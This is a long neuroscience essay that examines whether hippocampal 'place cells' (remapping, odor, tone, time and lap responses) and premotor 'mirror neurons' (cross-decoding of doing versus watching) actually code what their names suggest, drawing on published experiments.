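A place cell's place field is the part of an environment in which it fires. Even in purely spatial experiments, the field applies only to that environment. The review *Hippocampal Signatures of Episodic Memory* credits Muller and Kubie with first demonstrating this. They recorded the same cells while rats foraged in a round enclosure and in a square one, and where a cell fired in one was unrelated to where it fired in the other. In this change, which neuroscientists call remapping, a cell may stop firing, start firing or move its field to an unrelated spot.

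Remapping also depends on what the animal has experienced. The review describes an experiment in which Bostock and colleagues replaced a black card with a white one in an otherwise identical chamber. Few cells changed their firing the first time, but after several swaps the cells began to fire differently depending on the card.

In *Place cells in the hippocampus*, Alme, Miao and colleagues (2014) tested whether a cell's fields would start to repeat if a rat visited enough places. Seven rats chased crumbs in 11 similar square boxes, each in a different room, while the researchers recorded 342 cells in CA3, a subdivision of the hippocampus. They counted a cell as active in a room if it averaged at least 0.1 spikes per second there. By that measure, 39% of the cells were active in none of the rooms, 30% in one and 13% in two. The researchers also divided each box into 5-centimeter squares and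 compared the cells' firing rates in matching squares. The average correlation was 0.65 between successive recordings in the same room, but only 0.08 between different new rooms.

Twenty-one cells were active in six or more rooms, but only about 0.5 would be expected if every cell had the same chance of being active in a room. Similarly, a small group of concept cells responds far more often than the rest. Even the 21 place cells had unrelated fields in different rooms. *Effects of Novelty and Temporal Distance on Postexperience Spike Patterns* (2025) reports that cells in CA1, the subdivision that most of the experiments below recorded, have fields in more rooms than CA3 cells do.

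An observer can therefore tell where a rat is from a place cell's firing only if they already know which room the rat is in. A classifier trained to read position from these cells in one room would fail in the next. The claim that place cells code for location thus applies only within a familiar environment. Remapping also complicates every later test, because a cell that behaves differently in a new task may have a nonspatial function or may just have remapped.

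### Scented cups in nine positions

In the 1990s, neuroscientists disagreed about whether the hippocampus of other animals serves memory in general, as it does in people, or only memory for space. In *The global record of memory in hippocampal neuronal activity*, Wood, Dudchenko and Eichenbaum (1999) trained rats to approach a cup of scented sand on an open platform, using nine odors and nine cup positions. The rat could dig up food only if the odor differed from the previous one. Because each odor appeared in many positions, the researchers could separate a response to the smell from a response to the place, and both from a response to whether the smell had changed.

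Wood and colleagues recorded 127 hippocampal cells. Of these, 14 responded only to location, 10 only to a particular odor and 13 only to whether the odor matched the previous one. They concluded that nonspatial events are fundamental to what the hippocampus represents. These counts would justify the names "odor cell" and "match cell" about as well as "place cell".

The evidence for pure odor cells is weaker than the count suggests. John O'Keefe, who discovered place cells, and Julija Krupic note in their review *Do hippocampal pyramidal cells respond to nonspatial stimuli?* (2021) that the two cells with the best odor selectivity also depended strongly on location. They add that rats with hippocampal damage perform normally on a similar task. Rats apparently don't need the odor-related firing to recognize a recent smell.

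Many hippocampal cells have mixed selectivity, which means that one neuron is tuned to combinations of several variables. Suppose that a cell fires at these rates, in spikes per second:

| | Cup on the left | Cup on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Odor X | 20 | 2 |
| Odor Y | 2 | 2 |

The same cell will look like an odor cell if an experimenter keeps the cup on the left and changes the odor, and like a place cell if the experimenter keeps odor X and moves the cup. Both measurements are accurate, but the experimenter has to test the full grid of odors and positions to see that the cell responds to the combination. Odor and position are also just two of the many variables that might matter.

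### A tone that a rat moves with a joystick

Aronov, Nevers and Tank (2017), in *Mapping of a non-spatial dimension by the hippocampal/entorhinal circuit*, designed a task in which a rat changed the pitch of a sound instead of its own location. The rat pushed a joystick to start a tone at 2 kilohertz and kept pushing to raise the pitch. It received water if it let go while the tone was between 15 and 22 kilohertz. The tone rose at a different speed on each trial, so relying on elapsed time would not work well. The rats let go in the target range on 71% of trials, and their releases followed the pitch much more closely than the time.

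The researchers recorded 2,208 cells in CA1, and 40% changed their firing during the task. Many fired when the rat pressed or released the joystick, but others fired around a particular pitch, whether the tone reached it quickly or slowly. As the tone rose, one cell after another became active, much as place cells do when a rat runs along a track. The 40% includes cells active at any stage of the task, but O'Keefe and Krupic put the share tied to a particular frequency at 5.5%.

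Some of the same cells had place fields when the rats later searched a box for food. The joystick task also affected 25% of the 295 place cells, compared with 35% of the other cells. How strongly a cell was tuned to location was almost unrelated to how strongly the joystick task affected it. "Place cells" and "tone cells" are therefore overlapping groups. Aronov and colleagues proposed that the hippocampus can represent any continuous variable that matters to the animal, of which location is only the most familiar example.

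The cells' responses depended on more than the sound itself. When the researchers played the same rising tones to rats that were not doing the task, 1.7% of 295 cells responded, compared with 31% of these cells during the task. In two other rats, a reward followed each playback, and 20% of 248 cells responded. The rats had no control over the tone during either kind of playback, so the difference suggests that the cells respond when a sound leads to something the animal wants.

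The playback test doesn't rule out an effect of location, however. The chamber was the same, but the researchers had covered the joystick and the water spout, so the rats were probably no longer standing where they stood during the task. A cell that fires to a tone only when the rat is at the joystick would also have stopped firing. During the task, the researchers took care to keep the rats still, and later versions of the chamber had a port to hold the nose in place. That rules out head movements as the cause of the tone responses, but it doesn't show whether the cells would respond to the tones in another place.

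### Time cells

Elapsed time is harder to separate from location, because an animal that waits rarely stands still. In *Hippocampal "time cells" bridge the gap in memory for discontiguous events* (2011), MacDonald, Lepage and colleagues had rats examine one of two objects, wait in an empty compartment for about ten seconds and then sniff a pot with one of two odors. The rat could dig in the pot for a reward if the odor was the one paired with the object, and otherwise earned a reward elsewhere by leaving the pot alone.

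The researchers recorded 333 neurons in four rats, and 175 of the neurons fired during the wait. Each tended to fire at its own moment, and together they covered the whole ten seconds. The researchers called them time cells, by analogy with place cells. But the rats typically ran to the far end of the compartment, turned back and then reared against a wall, so a cell that fired two seconds into the wait might have been responding to the place the rat had reached.

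To separate the two, MacDonald and colleagues fitted statistical models that predicted each cell's firing from time, position or both. For 127 (73%) of the 175 cells active during the wait, using both gave better predictions than using either alone. Time alone best described 20 cells (11%), and position alone best described 28. Most "time cells" are therefore also place cells. In Alzforum's *A Time and a Place...Hippocampal Cells Map Both*, Eichenbaum, whose laboratory ran the experiment, said that the cells may not be dedicated to any one function and could map any stable feature of the environment.

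The researchers then roughly doubled the wait for three rats to test whether the cells keep time consistently. Of 80 active cells, 51 changed their firing in ways that fit neither a fixed time since the start nor a fixed fraction of the wait. Some stopped firing, and others began to fire at a new moment. MacDonald and colleagues call this "re-timing" and compare it with remapping. O'Keefe and Krupic describe these cells as shifting in proportion to the new wait, but the original analysis found only five that did. Like a place field, a time field applies only to the situation in which the researchers measured it.

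When an animal runs in place on a treadmill or wheel, cells that seem to track time may instead be tracking the distance it has run. When Kraus and colleagues varied a treadmill's speed, most cells followed some mixture of time and distance. Villette and colleagues let mice run in the dark and found sequences of active cells that tracked distance in 14 of 28 sessions, duration in three and a mixture in 11. O'Keefe and Krupic, who review both experiments, point out that the sequences appeared only while the mice were running and were not disrupted by short pauses. This suggests that the cells tracked distance more than duration. In a follow-up, cells could track distance on one day and duration on the next.

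### Counting laps

Perhaps the clearest case of a nonspatial signal comes from a 2020 study by Sun and colleagues. Mice ran four laps of a square track for each reward, which they always received in the same corner at the start of the first lap. In CA1, 72% of the cells had place fields. Of these, 31% fired at different rates from lap to lap, for example strongly on the second lap and weakly on the others, even though the mouse passed through the same place every time.

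The researchers could change the lap preference and the place field separately:

| Change | Place field | Preferred lap |
|---|---|---|
| Circular track instead of a square one | Remapped | Unchanged in 38% of the cells with strong lap preferences |
| Blocked input from the entorhinal cortex | Unchanged | Shifted |
| Different running time or distance after the reward | Not the purpose of the test | Unchanged |

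When the mice received a reward on every lap, the share of cells with lap preferences fell to 9%, so the signal depended on the reward dividing the run into groups of four laps.

O'Keefe and Krupic accept that this signal seems independent of place, but they doubt that the cells count laps. About half of the lap-sensitive cells fired most on the first lap, when the mouse had just eaten, so they may have responded to the reward. For each later lap, only about 5% of an animal's place cells fired most on that lap, and many of those fired on other laps too. A test of counting would have to show that the mice can tell which lap they are on and that they use this firing to do so.

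### The case for a spatial map

O'Keefe and Krupic accept that hippocampal cells respond to smells, tones and rewards, but argue that these responses are almost always tied to a place. On their account, the hippocampus builds a map of the surroundings, and other brain areas supply the features at each point. A "feature-in-place" cell fires in its place field only when a certain smell or object is there, or fires more when it is. The clearest cell reported in 1971, which responded to touch mainly in one place, already fit this description.

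If space is the framework for other information in the hippocampus, no cells should respond to smell regardless of place, a prediction that rival theories do not make. If the hippocampus treats all kinds of information alike, some cells should respond to place regardless of smell, some to combinations of the two, and some to smell regardless of place. Experimenters can look for this last group only by presenting the same smell or sound in more than one place.

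O'Keefe and Krupic therefore listed 65 studies of nonspatial responses and noted which had run that test. The table below groups their entries by subject.

| What the study examined | Studies listed | Varied the location | Found strong or complete dependence on location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smells and tastes | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Sounds | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Textures and visual cues | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Objects and other animals | 7 | 5 | 5 |
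| Goals and rewards | 30 | 17 | 15 |
| Running wheels, time and laps | 14 | 7 | 5 |
| Total | 65 | 38 | 33 (87%) |

The joystick experiment is among the 27 that did not vary the location. These studies can't support either side, because a tone-in-place cell and a pure tone cell would behave identically in them. The total counts two papers twice, once for smells and once for time.

Two experiments that did vary the location show why this matters. Komorowski and colleagues trained rats to choose one scented pot in one box and a different pot in another, and moved the pots around within each box. Only one of 52 neurons distinguished the odors wherever they were. By the end of learning, 31% of the cells responded to an odor in a particular place, up from 6% at the start. These cells had started as simple place cells.

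Itskov and colleagues trained rats to turn left for two vowel-like sounds and right for two others, on two platforms that faced in opposite directions in the same laboratory. A cell could therefore respond to sound in up to four combinations of platform and turn. Of the cells that responded to sound, 87% did so in only one combination, 13% in two and none in more. The sound code remapped, as place fields do, and the percentages are what one would expect if a cell's response to a sound in one place is independent of its response in another. The group found much the same with textures, where only six of the 21 cells that distinguished them on both platforms had the same preference on each.

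Five of the 38 entries did not show the expected dependence:

| Experiment | What it found |
|---|---|
| Wood and colleagues (1999) | 8% of cells responded to odor alone |
| MacDonald and colleagues (2011) | 11% of the cells active during the wait followed time alone |
| Gauthier and Tank (2018) | A few cells fired at the reward, even after it moved to another virtual environment |
| Sun and colleagues (2020) | Lap preferences could survive when place fields remapped |
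| Speakman and O'Keefe (1990) | Place fields stayed where they were when the goal moved |

The last of these counts as an exception only because the table's answers are limited to yes or no. Cells that keep firing in the same place regardless of the goal are good evidence for a spatial map, and O'Keefe and Krupic leave the study out when they discuss the exceptions. Gauthier and Tank's reward cells are a real exception, but they made up only 0.8% of the cells recorded. Their label may also depend on when they are tested. *Hippocampal neurons shift their activity backward in time to anticipate rewards* (Petrova, 2026) describes experiments in which reward-related firing moved earlier as mice learned a task and came to predict the reward.

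The 30 studies of goals and rewards need careful interpretation because animals behave differently when they have a goal. *Cortical dissociation of spatial reference frames during place navigation* (2025) points out that place fields usually cluster near goals in experiments where animals repeat the same path. When animals have to plan new paths from many starting points, the fields tend not to cluster. Place fields that seem to encode the goal may therefore reflect the habitual route instead.

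The review makes a strong case against the names "odor cell" and "tone cell". Its case for "place cell" is weaker. If a cell fires to odor X only in the left corner, its response depends on both the odor and the place, so it doesn't show that place is primary. The cell counts in the Komorowski experiment do support the primacy of space, because pure place cells made up 38% to 47% of the total, while pure odor cells were almost absent. Even so, O'Keefe and Krupic concede that a simple place cell might have responded differently to untested odors.

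Place responses also fail a test much like the one O'Keefe and Krupic apply to smells. Pettit, Yuan and Harvey (2022), in *Hippocampal place codes are gated by behavioral engagement*, recorded from mice in a virtual navigation task that the animals sometimes stopped performing. During these lapses, the mice kept moving through the same environment, but the place code deteriorated badly. The cells' firing therefore depended on what the mouse was doing as well as where it was. O'Keefe and Krupic acknowledge that attention matters, but consider it more important for features than for places.

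The spatial account also risks explaining too much. Rubin and colleagues recorded mice on two tracks in different parts of one laboratory while the cells' firing gradually drifted over days. A decoder trained to read elapsed time from the drift on one track was 65% accurate on the other, compared with 98% on the same track. O'Keefe and Krupic treat this as some evidence for a time signal that does not depend on place, but add that both tracks might belong to one map of the whole room. If any two locations can count as a single context, no cross-decoding result can refute the theory. O'Keefe and Krupic suggest a useful safeguard, which is to count two locations as different contexts only if simultaneously recorded place cells remap between them.

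### Planned actions instead of places or tones

The spatial and general accounts both assume that the cells represent something about the world, such as a location or a pitch. Zutshi and colleagues challenged this assumption in a 2025 *Nature* paper, which Yu (2026) summarizes in *Hippocampal neuronal activity is aligned with action plans*. They trained mice on a task in which position, tones and rewards varied independently and became more or less relevant. They recorded from many hippocampal cells at once and found tuning to all three. If they had stopped the analysis there, they could have reported place cells, tone cells and reward cells.

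Zutshi and colleagues then compared the animals' paths and sequences of actions. Firing followed the mouse's planned actions more closely than it followed the external cues, and it also varied with how uncertain the goal was. They concluded that the hippocampus generates sequences of activity internally, and that the animal's plan selects and updates them. On this view, cells appear to be tuned to places or tones because the animal's location and the tones it hears change as it carries out its plan.

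The joystick task shows how this could happen. The tone always started at 2 kilohertz and the target was always the same, so a 6-kilohertz tone always came at the same fraction of the way to releasing the joystick. Varying the speed separated pitch from time, but not from progress. Location and progress coincide in the same way on a straight track with food at the end. A cell that tracks progress toward a planned action will therefore look like a tone cell in the joystick task and a place cell on the track, and both names will be wrong. This interpretation also explains why so few cells responded when the rats merely heard the tones.

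Older findings also support this. Lee and colleagues recorded place cells in rats that had to alternate between left and right turns on a T-shaped maze. Of the place cells active on the shared stem, 70% fired differently depending on the rat's previous and next turn, even though the location was the same. Researchers call these neurons splitter cells. Varga, Petersen and colleagues (2024), in *Working memory features are embedded in hippocampal place fields*, found a continuum between cells that signal place and cells that reflect memory of the route, rather than two types. *Hippocampal CA1 neuronal ensembles efficiently discriminate routes during foraging- and homing-like task* (2026) reports that activity across many cells diverges early between different kinds of route.

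The action account has the most trouble explaining results from animals without a fixed destination. A rat foraging for scattered crumbs crosses the same spot from every direction and with different next moves, yet its place cells usually fire there whichever way it is heading. If firing depended mainly on the plan, it should vary far more between crossings. The account may well describe goal-directed tasks better than foraging. However, the evidence for it comes from recordings that relate firing to behavior, and only interventions can show whether the animal's plan selects the firing sequence or the sequence helps the animal plan.

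### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Supporters of the cognitive map also expect hippocampal activity to reflect goals, since a map is useful for getting somewhere, but they disagree about whether the activity points to the goal itself or follows the available routes. Several times a second, place cells fire in a rapid sequence that runs from the animal's current position to places ahead of it. *Hippocampal theta sweeps indicate goal direction during navigation* (July 2026) considers whether these "theta sweeps" sample movements the animal could make next or give the direction of a place of interest, regardless of which way the animal faces and which paths are open. The second interpretation would require something like a map. The paper finds that sweeps indicate the goal's direction, which favors the second interpretation and shows that firing related to a plan can itself be spatial.

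*Navigational strategy dictates hippocampal representation of space in an everyday memory task* (September 2026) kept the arena the same but varied whether rats had to find their way by directions relative to their own bodies or by the layout of their surroundings. The hippocampus represented space differently in the two versions of the task. Silencing it while the rats were deciding where to go impaired their performance only when they had to use the layout. This supports a causal claim about maps, but a narrower one than "the hippocampus is for navigation", because the rats could still navigate by the other strategy with the hippocampus silenced.

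The evidence for maps of sound in people is indirect. Listeners may associate high notes with high positions, so a task about pitch could also involve space. To avoid this, Billig, Sedley and colleagues (2026), in *Brain Bases for Navigating Acoustic Features*, used sounds that ranged from "beepy" to "noisy" depending on how many tones played at once. They confirmed that listeners did not link this scale to positions in space. In an fMRI scanner, 25 people remembered a target sound and adjusted another sound to match it. The hippocampus was more active during this task than during a control task with closely matched sounds and button presses, in which participants judged whether spoken numbers were odd or even.

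A place cell signals where a rat is now, so a direct counterpart would signal the sound a person is hearing now. In the scans, the current sound was represented most strongly in the auditory cortex, while the front of the right hippocampus represented the remembered target. This suggests that the hippocampus helps keep track of the destination, although fMRI can't rule out hippocampal cells that follow the current sound. Responses in such tasks also aren't limited to the hippocampus. *Brain-wide single-neuron bases of working memory for sounds in humans* (2025) reports varied responses in several brain regions while people held a tone in mind and then adjusted another.

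Maps and action plans may also overlap. Barnaveli, Viganò and colleagues (2025), in *Hippocampal-entorhinal cognitive maps and cortical motor system represent action plans*, taught people which outcomes followed from combinations of two movements. When the participants compared combinations, activity in their entorhinal cortex varied in a sixfold pattern with direction through an abstract space in which each location was a possible action. Researchers associate this pattern with grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced points as an animal moves around.

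### Predictions that could separate the accounts

Running the joystick task in two rooms and with two target frequencies could distinguish the three accounts. Suppose a cell fires most at 6 kilohertz in the original experiment.

| Account | Same target, different room | Same room, lower target |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial map with features in places | The cell stops firing to 6 kilohertz or prefers another tone | The cell still fires at 6 kilohertz |
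| General map of relevant variables | At least some such cells still fire at 6 kilohertz | The cell still fires at 6 kilohertz |
| Sequence driven by an action plan | The cell can keep its place in the sequence, because the plan is the same | The cell fires at a lower pitch, keeping its place between pressing and letting go |

The second column would distinguish the spatial account from the general one, and the third would distinguish both from the account based on planned actions. Researchers would need to confirm that ordinary place cells remap between the rooms, since otherwise the two rooms might share a map. They would also need to record many cells, because frequency-tuned cells make up only 5.5% of CA1, and a few exceptions in either direction would be easy to dismiss.

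The general account is the hardest of the three to refute in this way. Its supporters can treat the room as another relevant variable, and they too would then expect many cells to change between rooms. Eichenbaum and Neal Cohen had already added context to their theory that the hippocampus stores relations among events of every kind. O'Keefe and Krupic remark that if "context" means spatial context, this brings the theory closer to their own. The two sides would then still disagree about the minority of cells that keep the same preference everywhere, and about whether an animal's behavior depends on them.

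## Mirror neurons when doing and watching are compared

Testing place cells required new tasks, but mirror neurons are already defined by two tasks, performing an action and watching someone else perform it. The name implies that the cell's firing represents the same action in both. This couldn't be tested with the 1996 classification, which was based only on whether a cell responded to an action, not how strongly. The most influential experiments of the next decade instead looked for signs that mirror neurons respond to the goal of a watched action and not just to the movement the monkey sees.

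### Hidden grasps and different goals

Umiltà, Kohler and colleagues (2001), in *I Know What You Are Doing*, tested whether mirror neurons in area F5 still fire when the monkey can't see the grasp. An experimenter reached for an object, and on some trials an opaque screen hid the second half of the movement. On others, the experimenter made the same movement with no object there. Of the 37 mirror neurons tested in every condition, 19 responded to the hidden grasp. Seven of the 19 fired about as strongly as when the grasp was visible, and nine fired less.

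Two of the cells fired during the hidden grasp but not when the experimenter mimed it behind the screen. The monkey saw the same thing in both cases, and the hand followed the same path, so the firing must have depended on the monkey's knowledge that an object was there, not simply on the visible movement. This doesn't show that the cells represented the grasp as they would the monkey's own, because a cell that predicts the sight of a hand closing on an object would respond the same way.

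Fogassi, Ferrari and colleagues (2005), in *Parietal Lobe*, compared similar grasps made for different goals. They recorded from the inferior parietal lobule, which is connected to the premotor cortex, while monkeys grasped food to eat it or grasped an object to put it in a container. Of 165 cells that fired during grasping, 106 fired at different rates depending on what the monkey did next. The researchers ruled out several other explanations for this difference during the monkey's own actions. The cells they retested kept their preference when the monkey grasped identical food for both purposes, when it had to grip harder, and when a container near its mouth made the placing movement faster than the eating one.

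The researchers also recorded 41 mirror neurons while an experimenter performed the two actions. Thirty-one responded differently to grasping to eat and grasping to place, although they began firing before the experimenter had eaten or placed anything. Of 19 cells with a clear preference during the monkey's own actions, 16 preferred the same goal when the monkey watched. Most cells preferred eating, so roughly 9 to 12 of the 19 would have matched even if the two preferences were unrelated. The result is still better evidence for a shared code than the 1996 figures, because it compares firing rates.

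Fogassi and colleagues concluded that these cells allow a monkey to understand what someone intends to do. But the container was present only when the experimenter was going to place something in it, and the researchers acknowledge that its presence made the intention obvious. The cells may therefore have signaled what usually happens next when a container is present, which wouldn't require the monkey to work out an intention from its own motor experience. An experiment with two actions also can't show much about how closely the codes for doing and watching match, since a cell can prefer only one or the other.

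### Distance, viewpoint and suppressed firing

If a mirror neuron represents only the observed action, it should respond the same way to a grasp within the monkey's reach as to one beyond it. *Mirror neurons differentially encode the peripersonal and extrapersonal space of monkeys* (Caggiano, Fogassi and colleagues, 2009) reports that about half of F5 mirror neurons responded more strongly to one or the other. For some of these cells, the response depended on distance itself, and for others it depended on whether the monkey would be able to interact with the object. *Spatial and viewpoint selectivity for others' observed actions* similarly reports that 60.8% of 148 mirror neurons were sensitive to where a live action took place.

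In 2011 Caggiano's group also varied the angle from which monkeys saw an action. Many cells' responses changed with the angle, and only a subset responded the same way from every angle. The group had already suggested that some mirror neurons help the monkey work out how it might respond to an action it sees, as well as understand the action. A single cell could do both. A cell could also fire twice as much for nearby actions and still fire more for grasping than for placing at every distance, so sensitivity to location doesn't by itself rule out a shared code.

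Some F5 cells fire more when a monkey acts but less when it watches the same action. *Corticospinal Neurons in Macaque Ventral Premotor Cortex with Mirror Properties* (Kraskov, Dancause and colleagues, 2009) reports recordings from 64 F5 cells whose fibers run toward the spinal cord. While the monkey watched an experimenter pick up food, 14 of the cells fired more than at rest and 17 fired less. Of those 17, 14 fired more than at rest when the monkey picked up food itself. The firing of these 14 cells clearly distinguishes acting from watching, unlike that of a cell that responds the same way in both conditions. The researchers speculate that the drop in firing helps the monkey keep still. Earlier studies may have missed the drop because they mostly described cells that hardly fired at rest, so their firing could not fall much further.

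The same experiment weakens the claim that mirror neurons respond only to actions with a goal. In sessions without stray muscle activity, 52% of the cells changed their firing when the experimenter grasped food, and 29% did when the experimenter mimed the grasp without food.

Whether suppressed cells count as mirror neurons depends on the definition. Gallese and colleagues described cells that fire during both doing and watching. Many later researchers accept any cell whose activity changes in both conditions, even in opposite directions. This broader definition counts more cells as mirror neurons, but those cells are less likely to share a code. Because the definition changed, percentages from different decades are hard to compare.

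### Cross-decoding with three invented cells

To compare the two codes directly, researchers use cross-decoding, in which they train a classifier on activity during doing and test it on activity during watching. Suppose three cells each have a resting rate of 2 spikes per second. They respond identically to one another when the monkey lifts, twists or shifts an object, but differently from one another when it watches those actions. For each watched action, the classifier picks the action whose firing rate during doing was closest to the rate during watching.

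| Condition | Lift | Twist | Shift | Watched actions identified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing, all three cells | 30 | 20 | 10 | |
| Watching, cell A | 28 | 21 | 11 | 3 of 3 |
| Watching, cell B | 10 | 30 | 20 | 0 of 3 |
| Watching, cell C | 14 | 9 | 5 | 1 of 3 |

All three cells would pass the 1996 yes-or-no criterion, but only cell A clearly has a shared code. Cell B fires most for a lift among performed actions and for a twist among watched ones. A classifier trained on cell B's responses during watching could identify all three actions, so the cell carries information about them, but in a different code from the one for performing.

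Cell C's firing rates put the actions in the same order during doing and watching, but they are only about half as high during watching, so the classifier labels a watched lift as a shift. Whether the cell's code counts as shared depends on whether the cells that receive its signals can correct for the lower rate. Using more than one test therefore helps.

### Three actions on identical objects

Pomper and colleagues ran such tests on F5 cells in two monkeys. They used three identical-looking metal discs on a rotating table. One disc could only be lifted, one only twisted and one only shifted sideways, and a colored light showed which action the disc in front required. The monkey performed the actions in darkness, then watched a person opposite perform them with the lights on. It received the same reward for each action. Because the discs looked alike, a cell that responded to an object's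 appearance could not be mistaken for one that responded to the action.

Of 240 cells, 177 changed their activity both when the monkey acted and when it watched. The researchers divided each action into 12 periods, from the moment the hand left a start button until the reward, which gave 2,124 combinations of cell and period. The cell's firing distinguished between the watched actions in 458 combinations, but it also distinguished between the monkey's own actions in only 274 of those. The other 40% therefore could not contain a code shared by doing and watching.

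Pomper and colleagues applied three tests to the 274:

| Test for a shared code | Periods that passed, out of 458 | Cells with at least one such period, out of 177 | More than chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar firing rates for each action in both conditions | 28 (6%) | 23 (13%) | No |
| Same most or least preferred action | 84 (18%) | 38 (21%) | Yes |
| Classifier trained on doing identifies watched actions | 64 (14%) | 32 (18%) | Yes |

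The researchers estimated chance by repeatedly pairing each cell's activity during doing with a different cell's activity during watching. Two of the three tests found more matches than these random pairings produced. The periods with a shared code also formed a distinct group, in which a classifier trained on doing was almost as accurate as one trained on watching. The shared code is therefore real, but most of the code for watched actions is not shared.

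A cell's shared code can also change or disappear during an action. One cell preferred lifting around the time the hand touched the disc, then twisting and shifting a moment later, both when the monkey acted and when it watched. Most cells with a shared code in one period had a different code, or none for the monkey's own actions, in another. Depending on the test, only two or three cells used a shared code whenever they distinguished between watched actions.

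Many cells together might share a code that is hard to see in any one of them, so the researchers also trained classifiers on all 177 cells. When the disc reached its final position, a classifier trained on watching identified the watched action every time. A classifier trained on doing never got more than about 60% of the watched actions right, compared with a third for guessing. Its accuracy rose to as much as 80% when the researchers used only cells with a shared code, chosen separately for each period. That was still less accurate than the classifier trained on watching with all the cells, and to use such a code the brain would need some way to switch between cells from moment to moment.

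These results count against the strict idea of mirroring, in which the monkey's brain represents a watched action as if the monkey were performing it. But the experiment has two weaknesses. The person stood opposite the monkey, so when the person moved a disc to their right, it moved to the monkey's left. A cell that represents where the disc ends up from the monkey's viewpoint would fail the test for that reason alone. The monkey also had to rely on touch when it acted and on sight when it watched.

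Pomper and colleagues considered several other accounts of what the cells do. A purely sensory account could explain the differences between doing and watching, but not why firing in other experiments depended on whether the monkey could reach the object and what reward it expected. The cells might instead represent actions the monkey could take in response, but the monkey had no chance to respond in this experiment. The researchers favor a third account, "goal pursuit", in which the cells track progress toward an outcome from the monkey's point of view. The monkey got its drink when the person moved the disc into place, so it had reason to follow each step and notice if something went wrong.

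The researchers don't yet know whether the cells follow the monkey's goal or the person's. They propose varying only the person's reward, in a way the monkey can predict. This should not affect the cells' firing if they follow the monkey's goal. If they follow the person's goal, their firing should change with the person's reward in the same way as it does with the monkey's own. The 2023 experiment can't by itself show that the cells follow a goal, because the grip, the movement and the disc's final position changed together from one action to the next.

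### What populations of cells have in common

A classifier trained on doing might also fail on watching because the two codes are organized alike but carried by different combinations of cells. The distances between actions can be the same in both codes, just as two maps of the same four towns can show the same distances even if one is rotated. A reader would have to rotate one map to line up the towns' positions. Several recent studies look for this kind of similarity, which researchers often call shared geometry.

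In *Progressively shifting patterns of co-modulation among premotor cortex neurons*, Zhao and Schieber (2025) recorded mirror neurons in three monkeys while the monkeys handled four objects and while they watched a person do the same. For each millisecond, they identified the combinations of neurons whose firing rose and fell together in ways that distinguished the four actions. These combinations shifted steadily throughout each trial, whether the monkeys were acting or watching. But the combinations for acting had little or no overlap with those for watching in two of the monkeys, and only some overlap in the third.

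The researchers then used canonical correlation analysis, which looks for a way to line up two sets of activity. Here it gives three correlations, which would all be 1 for a perfect match. While the hand held the object at the end of the movement, doing and watching had correlations of 0.73, 0.54 and 0.39. Two random samples of doing trials matched better, at 0.88, 0.74 and 0.55, but two samples of watching trials reached only 0.65, 0.46 and 0.24. Watching activity varies so much between trials that two samples of it matched each other less well than watching matched doing, so noise could explain part of the apparent difference between the two codes.

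The method chooses the best alignment after seeing both sets of activity. It can show that a translation between the codes exists, but not that the brain uses one. A stricter test would fit the alignment to three actions and check whether it predicts the activity for the fourth.

The similarity researchers find also depends on which part of the activity they compare. Many cells become more active when any movement begins. Zhao and Schieber removed this common rise and fall and kept only the differences between actions. They note that studies that keep the common activity tend to find greater similarity between doing and watching. Such similarity is much weaker evidence of mirroring if it reflects a general response to any action rather than a shared code for specific actions.

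Jerjian, Sahani and Kraskov (2020), in *Movement initiation and grasp representation in premotor and primary motor cortex*, report one of the better results for defenders of mirroring. They recorded neural activity while monkeys grasped objects, watched someone else do so or withheld a movement. In F5, the main patterns of activity during doing overlapped with those during watching more than expected by chance. In the primary motor cortex, which controls movement more directly, the overlap was no greater than expected by chance, and early activity during watching looked more like activity when the monkey held back a movement. This supports Kraskov's earlier suggestion about keeping still. But even in F5, patterns that captured over 90% of the variation during doing captured less than 20% of it during watching.

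The newest of these studies links the overlap to hand movement. In *Dynamic population coding of kinematic structure across executed and observed actions*, Chatzimichail, Paschalidis and colleagues (2026) recorded 433 premotor cells, including 285 mirror neurons, while monkeys used four grips on different objects or watched a person use them. For each of the 240 mirror neurons with enough data, they ranked the four grips by the strength of the cell's response and compared the rankings from the two conditions. In 67 cells (28%), the rankings were similar enough to count as congruent.

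Cross-decoding worked in both directions from the middle of the movement onward, but only because of these 67 cells. It failed with 67 other cells chosen at random. This is unsurprising, since the researchers had selected the congruent cells for responding similarly in both conditions. More surprisingly, the other cells supported some cross-decoding after the researchers aligned the activity from doing and watching. The similarity between the two is therefore a matter of degree, and cells that don't match individually can still contribute to it.

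Chatzimichail and colleagues could also predict finger and wrist positions and speeds from the cells' activity. A model fitted to activity recorded while the monkey watched a person's hand could predict the monkey's own hand movements well enough to tell the grips apart, but a model fitted to activity during doing did not work for watching. The researchers suggest that activity during doing includes extra components that watching lacks. Premotor cells that were active only during doing followed hand movements about as closely as mirror neurons did, so following hand movements isn't unique to mirror neurons.

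If hand movement explains the firing, "mirror neurons" may track how an action unfolds more than what it is for. But hand movement can't explain all of it, because Umiltà and colleagues' cells responded differently to real and mimed grasps with the same hand path. The 2026 results could also reflect the objects themselves. Each object required its own grip, so a cell that responded to the object could appear to respond to the grip in both conditions. A simple response to the object's appearance is less likely, because the cells carried no information about the coming grip when the monkey first saw the object before watching. Using several grips on the same object would test this more directly. The researchers also measured hand movements and brain activity in separate sessions, so they could not check whether the two varied together from trial to trial.

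### Watched actions that matter to the observer

The clearest evidence so far of a shared code in people comes from the superior parietal lobule, which is higher in the parietal cortex than the area Fogassi and colleagues studied. In *Hierarchical and Context-Dependent Encoding of Actions*, Bougou, Gamez and colleagues (2025) recorded from two people with paralysis in all four limbs. The participants tried to lift, slide or rotate something with either hand, or watched videos of the same actions. In the superior parietal lobule, a classifier trained on attempted actions identified watched ones with peak accuracies of 77% and 80%. When trained on watched actions and tested on attempted ones, it reached 77% and 92%. Cross-decoding in the motor cortex was weaker and depended on the recording site and the feature, and it failed at one of the three sites.

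The researchers then told one of the participants to attempt an action while a video showed either the same action or a different one. When the video didn't matter to the task, they could not identify the watched action from activity in any of the recorded areas. When the participant also had to report something about the video afterward, they could identify it from activity in the superior parietal lobule, with up to 53% accuracy, but still not from the motor cortex. The parietal cells also represented watched actions when the participant only had to watch.

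Therefore, at least in this area, seeing an action doesn't seem to trigger mirroring automatically. Put more simply, the participant ignored the video when it didn't matter. The result comes from one person, and a small sample of cells may miss information that other cells carry. Even so, it shows that researchers can't assume a cell that responds to watched actions in one task will do so in another.

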